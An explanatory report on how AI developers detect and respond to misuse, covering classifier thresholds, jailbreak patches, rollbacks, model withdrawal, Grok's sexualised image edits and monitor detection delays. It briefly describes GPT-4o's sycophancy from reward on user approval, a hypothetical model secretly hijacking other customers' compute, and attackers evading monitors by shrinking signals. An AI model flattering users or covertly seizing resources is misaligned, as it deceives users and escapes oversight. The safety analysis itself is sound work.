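A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose a request for ransomware scores 95 out of 100, a request to find flaws in a program scores 60, and a request to fix a spelling mistake scores 5. A threshold of 70 blocks only the ransomware request. Lowering the threshold to 40 adds a safety margin, the range from 40 to 70, but also stops people from checking their own software for flaws.

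The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. If a new jailbreak lowers the ransomware request's score from 95 to 55, the request gets through at a threshold of 70 but not at 40. The lower threshold also blocks some harmless users' requests, even when nobody is attacking.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Retraining changes the scores, so it can reduce both, as it did with Sangfor's role-play requests. A sensible response to an urgent finding may therefore be to lower the threshold on the first day and raise it again once a retrained classifier is ready.

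Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any of its earlier models. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When that happened, the system sent the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The average combines people who were never blocked with security staff and biologists who were probably blocked constantly.

### The Fable 5 repair and later adjustments

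Anthropic took Fable 5 offline to comply with the US export controls and, while it was offline, added a new classifier to stop the method that Amazon's researchers had reported. The classifier blocked that method in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in a very small share of cases the model might still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extremely strong.

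The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" in Amazon's report. Anthropic published no separate figure for modified versions of that technique, and the 2024 experiment suggests the figure would be lower. The company also didn't say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't tell whether the patch was worth the disruption to programmers.

A false alarm annoys users much less than a refusal would because they still get an answer from Opus 4.8, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms. But sending requests to a weaker model protects people only if that model can't do the same harm. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could do the tasks in Amazon's report, so the switch doesn't keep that help from an attacker unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The patch is useful mainly if the method could also have given attackers access to abilities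 that only Fable 5 has.

The Fable 5 repair took about two weeks. In 2025, Anthropic had needed only 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one to two hours to test it, although release could take days. The Fable 5 repair may have been harder, but officials also rejected Anthropic's first changes, so much of the time probably went to review and negotiation, which faster training wouldn't have shortened.

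Anthropic's next large adjustment loosened a safeguard instead. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help they couldn't find elsewhere. It chose this over delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains how it later narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

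Patients could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained little. The 85% figure measures how much less the classifier interfered. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it didn't publish a miss rate, so it's unclear whether any protection was lost.

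At the start of September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, which may be the same improvement, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the blocks. If such users move to a model with weaker safeguards, the original developer also can no longer notice any misuse by them.

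Biology classifiers seem to change often. Anthropic reported in October that it tested three generations of them in its bug bounties between 20 April and 11 September. A finding about one version may not apply to the next, so a developer needs to repeat old attacks on each new classifier, as Sangfor does.

### When a patch is not enough

Some jailbreaks exploit the design of a safeguard, which training on more examples won't fix. In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected to fix many weaknesses within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but allowed weeks or months for attacks that required a new kind of defence. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, had to replace classifiers that read questions and answers separately, and then found a way to run the replacement with about a fortieth of the computation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody got it to answer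 all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

How long a broad jailbreak can safely stay open depends on what people want to do with it. An attacker who wants one working exploit may need only an afternoon. For chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than 10 to 20 percent of days. It considered this acceptable because it expected someone building such a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It said it was less sure of its protection against someone who needed help only briefly.

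Attackers also reword their requests when a patch stops them. Fable 5's notices make this easier because attackers learn at once that an attempt has failed. Anthropic could silently send blocked requests to the weaker model, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic's earlier tests give some reason for optimism about broad attacks. Of 339 people who got past its classifiers on a first question about chemical weapons, only four did so on all eight questions, after an average of about 50 hours each. They also had a grader's feedback on the quality of their answers, which a real attacker would lack.

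Patching a safeguard works worst when the harmful request is the same as a legitimate one. Researchers isolated toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and growing a dangerous pathogen can be a step towards a vaccine. Anthropic says that in cybersecurity, a professional test differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text alone, so training it on more examples would mostly make it block professionals.

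Anthropic faced this problem in a case of suspected biological misuse. The National (2026) reports that the company distrusted the research partly because of the institution linked to its grant. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and said it was using what it had learned to improve detection. The bans were probably more precise than a classifier trained to block such requests, which would also block honest scientists. Anthropic has opened a programme that gives vetted life-science professionals access with looser biology safeguards.

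Patching a classifier also fails when traffic never reaches it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' exchanges for 11 months. Retraining the classifiers during that time would not have affected those exchanges. After releasing a patch, a developer therefore has to try the original jailbreak through every product and access route, including those that only its staff and contractors use.

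## Restricting features, restoring earlier versions and withdrawing models

When misuse continues after a patch, or is too dangerous to leave until a patch is ready, the developer has to remove users' access to an account, a feature, the newest version or the whole model.

O'Brien and colleagues divide these corrections into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on what it can do, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They also suggest returning to an earlier version several times as a fallback, though they don't list it as a separate group.

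### From banning one account to withdrawing a model

The table lists the main measures roughly in order of how many people they affect. The times are for a developer that has built the necessary controls in advance.

| Measure | How fast it acts | What it breaks | Misuse it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account or key | Minutes, once staff have identified it | That customer's work, and any product built on the account | The same person's other accounts, and everyone else who knows the method |
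| Limit rates or tools | Minutes to hours | Automated work by heavy users | Harm that takes only a few answers |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes to hours | Every harmless use of the feature | The same output through another feature or product |
| Limit access to verified users | Hours if a list exists, weeks if not | Access for everyone not on the list | Dishonest customers on the list, and thieves who steal their accounts |
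| Restore an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Software that depends on the newer version | Anything the older version also does |
| Withdraw the model | Under five hours for Fable 5 | Everything customers have built on it | Use of other models, and answers people already have |

Banning an individual's account affects few people, but when the account belongs to a company that has built an app on the model, a ban cuts off all the app's users to stop one of them. The model's developer often can't tell those users apart, so it needs an agreement that the company will identify the offender and block them from the app.

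Rate limits are suited to misuse that depends on a high volume of requests. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that raised its hourly limit, which made autonomous agents practical, and then restored the old limit in response to misuse. The company exempts customers it has already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services, and keeps the limit for several months while it identifies the attackers. A rate limit could also have slowed the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude made several requests a second. It would not stop a jailbreak that produces a working exploit in one answer.

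Developers can also limit what a model can do. They can stop it from browsing the web, end each session after a set number of answers, or prevent customers from training their own versions. They can reduce the amount of text it can process at once, which makes it worse at long tasks, but any customer's prompt above the new limit will then fail.

An allowlist restricts access to named users, so a hospital can keep using a model while the developer shuts out nearly everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest one for a scenario in which someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. Safety-critical customers keep the model, and everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer has a fix. In another of their scenarios, the company decides against an allowlist because attackers who can get past its filters might also break into a listed customer's account. That risk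 is realistic, since Microsoft and Anthropic have described thefts of customers' keys.

Withdrawing a model gets harder the longer people have used it. Microsoft shut down its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other companies to depend on it. When a model is built into many products, withdrawing it breaks them all at once, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries people could die as a result.

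The developer also loses customers, who may move to a competitor with the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers could share part of the cost when one of them has to withdraw a model, much as shipowners pool money to cover one another's largest losses. This would give developers less reason to hesitate, but the pool would need rules to stop a careless developer from relying on the others to pay.

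The order in the table isn't fixed, since switching off a little-used feature may inconvenience fewer people than a rate limit on everyone. Developers can also combine measures, for example by limiting tools for the public but not for verified customers.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback helps only if the earlier version is safer against the misuse that staff have found, so the developer has to try that misuse on the earlier version before restoring it.

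Older versions often resist jailbreaks less well. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, going back from GPT-6 Astra to its predecessor would have raised the success rate from 8.5% to 41%. The older model is also less capable, so each successful jailbreak would be less useful to an attacker. A rollback therefore makes more sense when the danger comes from a new ability than when it comes from weak refusals.

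Old safeguards also lack recent fixes. Suppose a developer releases a model in March and by June has retrained its classifier to block four new jailbreaks. If the developer then restores the whole system as it stood in February, any of the four that worked on the February model will work again, and attackers will have had months to share them.

To avoid this, the developer needs separate switches for the model, its instructions and its classifiers. Staff can then restore February's weights and keep June's classifiers. But separate switches also let staff run combinations that nobody has tested. For example, a probe trained on the internal calculations of one set of weights may give wrong results on another, so staff would have to restore a matching probe as well. They need a record of which versions ran together, and they should test in advance the combination they would restore in an emergency.

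Earlier versions may also be unsafe. O'Brien and colleagues recommend withdrawing them too when it is unclear whether restoring one would solve the problem. In their most extreme scenario, a model secretly hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts it down and does not replace it with an older model until it has checked the older ones for the same behaviour.

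A staged release makes a rollback easier. The developer first gives the new version to a small share of users and keeps the old one running for the rest, so it can roll back by moving those few users to the old version. This works well for catching faults that affect many conversations but badly for catching rare misuse. If 100 out of 10 million daily conversations are harmful, a release to 1% of users will include about one of them a day, and the classifiers may miss it.

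Customers also need a plan, because their software may depend on the current version's answer format or on a tool the old version lacks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. The contract should state that the developer may restrict the model. Any uptime guarantee needs an exception for emergencies, or the developer will have a financial reason to bring a dangerous model back early.

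Cloud companies that resell a model complicate rollback. If a reseller runs its own copy of the weights, the developer may be unable to replace that copy, and people could keep misusing the faulty version through the reseller. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who hosts the model and to require partners to apply the same corrections.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked incident plans suited to AI supply chains third among the most cost-effective priorities. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but an incident plan that includes the reseller's emergency phone number costs little.

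### How OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, not because of misuse, but few developers have described a rollback in as much detail.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

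OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of the expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy, since people tend to enjoy being flattered.

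OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, completed it the next day, and started the rollback on Monday 28 April. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

Everyone had the faulty version for about three days before the rollback began. OpenAI spent most of that time confirming that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt the night it was sure. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A faster rollback would have saved at most a day. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI would still have needed someone to check the answers for flattery, because its figures showed that users were satisfied.

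OpenAI promised to consider blocking a release over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when it can't measure them exactly and the user trial looks good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else.

OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It later promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Announcing updates also helps with rollbacks, because a customer who notices strange answers can report that they began with a particular update.

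### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI, which made the chatbot Grok, also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to alter photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. The account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

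The number of images rose 14-fold after Musk publicised the feature, but users had already been making these edits. Restoring the version of 30 December would therefore have achieved little. xAI would have had to restore a version without photo editing, which amounts to switching the feature off.

Estimates of the share of sexualised images depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of the account's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which researches online abuse, put the share at 65%, counting men and children as well as women, and including people in swimwear or underwear. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), dated 5 January, found people in minimal attire in 53% of the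 images it analysed.

The Center analysed a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled its results up to 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. The true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 because of sampling error alone, and the Center may also have misjudged some ages. It didn't examine the prompts, so its total for sexualised images doesn't distinguish altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok made from text alone, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes.

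None of these figures directly measures how many images were made without consent. But if only a tenth of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who hadn't consented, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

X first tried to deal with offenders individually. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said the company removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts, and treats people who prompt Grok to make such content like people who upload it. Suspending accounts can work against a small group of offenders, but Grok's account was posting nearly half a million images a day. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Grok can generate posts by itself, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

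On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. But paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, and Futurism (2026) pointed out that Grok's web version still allowed this for free.

On 14 January X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In a statement carried by Newswav, it also said it was blocking the generation of such images on X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". xAI said it had restricted image editing for all Grok users (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*).

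The restrictions still left several ways to make the images. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cited reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

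xAI could have switched off the editing of people's photographs in every product at once. People would have lost a form of entertainment for a few weeks, which is a small cost compared with shutting down a model that hospitals or programmers depend on. The delay did far more damage. On the conservative estimate, the account posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Switching the feature off on 5 January, three days before the first general restriction, might have prevented about 600,000 of them.

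In a statement quoted by Taylor Wessing, the company said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes has unexpected results and that it fixes such bugs immediately. This doesn't fit most of what happened. Users didn't need a jailbreak to get bikini images from Grok, because they could ask in plain words, and Musk had publicised the feature. X and xAI did not respond when Conger and colleagues asked for comment.

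Poor preparation better explains the slow response. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. A team that small can't watch a service around the clock or work out every way users can reach a feature. Vergnolle is arguing for stricter enforcement, but the gaps in X's restrictions are consistent with her account.

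Regulators acted quickly at first. The UK's Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By that day, Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). X announced its broadest restriction two days later. Regulatory pressure may well have helped, but so many governments were objecting at once that the decision can't be credited to any one of them. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, and the UK's privacy regulator opened another on 3 February.

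Regulators take much longer to reach a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October without any findings, and Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The EU's investigation was also unfinished in early December, according to Vergnolle.

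British law had the same gap as X's restrictions. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share on X, but generally not images that a chatbot makes privately for one user. Pornographic images are an exception, but the relevant duty is only to keep children from seeing them. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

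In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated a Reuters finding that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article gave no date for Reuters' tests, so they may reflect Grok's behaviour in October or some months earlier.

### Weights that anyone can download

These measures all require the developer to control the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, it can't ban people who have the files, return them to an older version or withdraw the model from them. It can delete its own download page, but anyone with a copy can keep running the model and share it.

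Deleting a model's download page still helps somewhat, because many people will take whichever version is easiest to find, and the developer can offer a safer one instead. Websites that host models can also remove copies. They could recognise an unaltered file by its exact hash, but anyone can change the hash by training the model slightly further or saving it in another format.

Companies that rent out computing power have more influence over large operations, because running a big model for many users takes a lot of expensive hardware, which most operators rent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies check the identity of customers who rent unusually large amounts, such as a new user who wants more than 1,000 chips for three months. They also propose a direct line for police to report misuse. If someone used a published model to run an "undressing" website, for example, the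 company renting out the computers could shut down the website's service and help investigators identify the customer.

Having a computing company shut down a harmful service wouldn't stop a person who runs a small model at home, and investigators must first trace the service to the right company. Computing companies could look for misuse themselves by reading customers' prompts, but that would intrude on many harmless customers, some of whom rent their own machines to keep their data private.

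A published model can also help attackers defeat the safeguards on models that developers still control. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past another company's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company withdraws its own model, obtains a copy of the leaked one, and uses it to generate attacks for training better filters. Developers can train filters this way whenever a capable open model appears, without waiting for an attack.

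A developer has the most control over a model before publishing its weights. The developer can first offer the model through its own service for some months and see how people misuse it, while restricting or withdrawing the model is still possible, although some misuse will appear only later. After publication, the developer can still warn likely targets about what the model can do, for example by telling software companies which kinds of flaws the model finds so that they can fix their products.

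## Speed against accuracy

A developer that receives a report of misuse can restrict its model immediately and check the report afterwards, or wait until it has checked the report. A short formula gives the confidence the developer needs before imposing a restriction, which varies greatly from one restriction to another.

### When to act before checking

Let *p* be the probability that the report is real. Let *c* be the hourly loss to harmless users from acting on a false report. Let *h* be the hourly harm that acting on a real report prevents, minus the hourly loss it causes harmless users.

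For each hour of checking, a developer that has already acted gains *h* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. On average, acting first is better when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *c*. It is 10% if *h* is nine times *c*, and 50% if they are equal. This is convenient because nobody can measure either exactly. The length of the check doesn't affect the threshold, since the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to it.

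Suppose someone reports a jailbreak that makes a coding model write and run attacks on other people's computers. If the report is real, the attacks do $50,000 of damage an hour (an invented figure). The developer could stop most of the attacks by switching off the feature that lets the model run programs, or all of them by withdrawing the model.

| | Switch off the feature | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
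| Damage stopped per hour if the report is real | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss to harmless users per hour (*c*) | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Net harm prevented per hour (*h*) | $36,000 | $10,000 |
| Act before checking if *p* exceeds | 10% | 80% |

A developer that thinks the report is 30% likely to be real should switch off the feature immediately but keep the model available. The 80% figure overstates the case for withdrawal because it compares withdrawal with doing nothing. Once the feature is off, withdrawing the model would prevent only another $10,000 of damage an hour and cost harmless users another $36,000, so it would not be worthwhile even if the developer were certain the report was real.

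For blocking a single answer, *c* is so small that a developer can act on automated alerts even when most of them are false.

### One-off costs, growing harm and irreversible harm

Switching off the feature might also interrupt work that customers have in progress, which would cost $20,000 however long the restriction lasts. This cost counts only if the report is false, since the developer would eventually have to switch the feature off anyway if the report were real. With a two-hour check, acting on a false report now costs $28,000 and acting on a real one saves $72,000, so the threshold rises from 10% to 28%. With a 20-hour check, it rises only to 12%. A developer that can check quickly therefore has more reason to wait for the result.

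Harm can also grow during the check, for instance when someone posts a jailbreak publicly and others copy it. Suppose that switching off the feature would prevent a net $1,000 of harm in the first hour, and that this amount doubles every hour. Ignoring the one-off cost, the threshold is 80% in the first hour, 33% in the fourth and 20% in the fifth. A developer that puts the probability at 30% should spend four hours checking and then switch the feature off, even if it has learned nothing new. If it kept using the first hour's 80% threshold, it might still be checking in the eighth hour, when the harm would have reached $128,000 an hour. An early restriction is worth more than in this example if it also stops the jailbreak from spreading, since people have little reason to share one that no longer works.

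Irreversible harm can lower the threshold much further. Suppose that if a misuse report is real, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each hour the model stays available that someone uses it for an attack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is then $1 million an hour. If withdrawing the model costs harmless users $40,000 an hour, the developer should withdraw it when the report is more than 4% likely to be real.

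That result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is a guess. Anyone who wants a model taken offline can imagine a disaster large enough to justify it. It is better to ask how much withdrawal would lower the chance of the disaster, which was the weak point in the case for suspending Fable 5. Restricting a model can also do irreversible harm, for example if a hospital depends on it.

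Averaging losses treats a tiny chance of a catastrophe as equal to a certain, moderate loss. Many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid the catastrophe, and a developer that agrees with them should act at a lower probability than the formula gives. It should choose that lower probability before an incident, when nobody is pressing for a particular answer.

### How long a monitor takes to notice

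The first sign of misuse is often a change in the developer's own logs, so the developer has to decide how much evidence a monitor should collect before it raises an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new jailbreak raises the average to 110. A single hour with 110 flags is weak evidence of a jailbreak, because about one ordinary hour in six is that busy. The CuSum (cumulative sum) method combines evidence from many hours. Each hour, the monitor subtracts 105 from the number of flags, divides the result by 10 and adds it to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. In ordinary traffic, the total tends to fall back towards zero. After the jailbreak appears, it rises by about 0.5 an hour until it crosses a limit and sets off the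 alarm.

The unit of this total is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds that something has changed by about 2.7. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the main result. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average information in each observation:

delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information per observation

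In the example, each hour supplies 0.5 nats. If the developer accepts one false alarm a month (720 hours), the delay is ln(720) / 0.5, or about 13 hours. The delay falls to about 6 hours with one false alarm a day and rises to about 18 hours with one a year.

Tolerating more false alarms saves little time. Going from one false alarm a month to one a day, a 30-fold increase, saves about seven hours. Doubling the information in each observation saves about as much time without adding false alarms. A developer could do this by, for example, linking related accounts or using a more accurate classifier.

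False alarms also add up across monitors. A developer with 50 monitors, each giving one false alarm a month, has to deal with nearly two a day. To cut the total to one a month, it would have to set each monitor to give one every 50 months, which would raise the delay from 13 hours to 21.

The formula assumes that observations are independent, that the monitor knows what traffic looks like before and after the change, and that the change is sudden and lasting. Under these conditions, CuSum has the shortest possible worst-case delay. The formula somewhat underestimates the delay because it leaves out smaller terms. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a change of the same size as in the example, using a related method, and found an average delay of 18.6 observations. The corresponding simple formula gives about 15.

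Real traffic breaks the assumptions that observations are independent and that the form of misuse is known. Use of a model rises on weekday mornings and after product launches, so one busy hour tends to follow another. Nobody knows in advance what a new jailbreak will look like in the logs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a monitor should judge each observation in light of earlier ones and allow for traffic that keeps changing after the first shift.

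Attackers can also make the change smaller. In another of Veeravalli and Banerjee's illustrations, the average moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the method took about 500 observations to detect the change, which would be about three weeks of hourly counts. Researchers have begun to study this problem directly, as in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026).

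Real monitors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested how quickly detectors could detect that a language model had started making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens. The best detector caught fewer than a third of cases and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Itkin found that it used less than a quarter of the information available to it. If a misuse monitor used the same fraction, the 13-hour delay would become about 59 hours.

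### What delay costs on social media

Researchers have measured the effect of delay more thoroughly in content moderation than in AI. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used records that platforms file in an EU database when they remove content. They estimated how long content removed in 2024 had been online, looking only at content the platforms themselves had labelled illegal.

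| Platform | Removals examined | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

The averages combine types of content that stayed up for very different lengths of time. Copyright violations made up 92% of YouTube's removals, so its average is weak evidence of how the company handles dangerous material. Hate speech stayed on YouTube for about 12 days. On TikTok, material that endangered children stayed up for about one day, while fraudulent content stayed up for 54 days.

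Truong and colleagues then simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, using connections from real Twitter data. The simulated users wrote messages and reshared ones they had seen, favoring recent and popular ones. At each step the program deleted some of the illegal messages from every feed, at a rate that matched a chosen average delay. The researchers ran the simulation 70 times for each delay and 70 times with no removals.

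Removing illegal content in less than nine hours on average cut the amount in people's feeds, its views and the number of people who saw it by about 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, views and the number of people reached fell by only about 60%. When the delay exceeded 46 days, removal hardly changed how much illegal content was in circulation. TikTok and Facebook removed content faster than that, while Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube took much longer.

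The simulation assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones and equally easy to detect. The audit covers only a small and possibly unusual share of removals, because platforms label more than 99% of the content they remove as a breach of their own terms rather than as illegal. Truong and colleagues also left out the platform X because its data looked suspicious.

An earlier study of real posts found an even smaller benefit from removal within a day. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined Facebook posts from 2,551 US news sources around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Posts received 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, half of the removed posts came down within about 21 hours, but removal prevented only 21% of the engagement they would have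 received. Six days after the attack, Facebook began removing older posts, which prevented less than 1% of their engagement.

Goldstein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Facebook had removed a post or the publisher had deleted it. Their measure also differs from those in the simulation, so the 21% and the 60% can both be correct. The gap between them is still a good reason not to treat nine hours as a precise deadline.

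These results apply to AI only when the misuse spreads in a similar way. Jailbreaks posted on a popular forum spread this way, and so do sexualised images that a chatbot publishes on a social network, as Grok did. Restricting the chatbot prevents new images but does nothing about copies of the existing ones.

A scam network that uses a model to translate its messages harms people at a fairly steady rate. If the network would otherwise have operated for 100 days, banning it on day 30 prevents about 70% of the harm, whereas removing a typical Facebook post after 30 hours prevents less than 10% of the engagement. Acting against such a network can therefore still be worthwhile when a developer discovers it late, despite the social media findings. But if one answer is enough to do the damage, even a response within nine hours is far too slow.

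One finding probably does apply to AI developers. Most of the platforms reported that they usually acted within 24 hours of being told about illegal content, so Truong and colleagues concluded that much of the delay came before anyone flagged it. A developer in the same position would gain more from better detection than from faster decisions.

### Legal deadlines and wrongful removal

Several governments have set deadlines for removing content.

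| Rule | What platforms must remove | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation, applied since June 2022 | Content named in an official removal order | 1 hour after receiving the order |
| Germany's former Network Enforcement Act | Obviously illegal content | 24 hours (7 days for other illegal content) |
| US Take It Down Act, enforced since 19 May 2026 | Intimate images shared without consent, and known identical copies | 48 hours after a valid request |
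| India's amended IT Rules, applied since 20 February 2026 | Unlawful content that the authorities have flagged | 3 hours (2 hours for intimate images shared without consent) |

These deadlines change what a mistake costs the platform, though they can't shorten the time before anyone notices the content. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that breaks the US rule faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* explains that a single complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows that someone made a valid request and the image is still online.

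Removing a lawful picture costs the platform almost nothing. If it costs $10, and the platform is certain to be penalized for leaving up an unlawful picture, then under the formula it should remove any picture with more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being unlawful. This policy is best for the platform but not for the people whose pictures it removes, because the formula leaves out their losses.

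The EU's one-hour rule for removing terrorist content creates a similar incentive. A platform can't contest a removal order before carrying it out and may face a penalty if it refuses. For *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 62 experts, including officials, platform staff and academics. It found that smaller platforms in particular were likely to defer to the authorities, and that Muslims and Arabic speakers ran a higher risk of losing legitimate posts.

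The interviews are evidence of pressure to remove too much, but they don't show how often mistakes occur, and the agency doesn't present them as representative. Authorities also used the power sparingly at first, issuing about 350 orders by the end of 2023, according to Pingen (2024) in *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online*.

Truong and colleagues cite a larger set of figures from the Future of Free Speech project, which tracked comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden for two weeks in 2023. Of the comments that disappeared, between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. Not all of these were wrongly removed, because the count includes comments that users deleted themselves. Platforms may also remove legal comments that break their rules.

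In 2020, France passed a law requiring platforms to remove illegal content within 24 hours. Its Constitutional Council struck down the rule, objecting that platforms would have to judge whether content was illegal without time to wait for a court. The EU's Digital Services Act, which replaced Germany's deadlines, requires platforms to act "expeditiously" but does not specify a number of hours.

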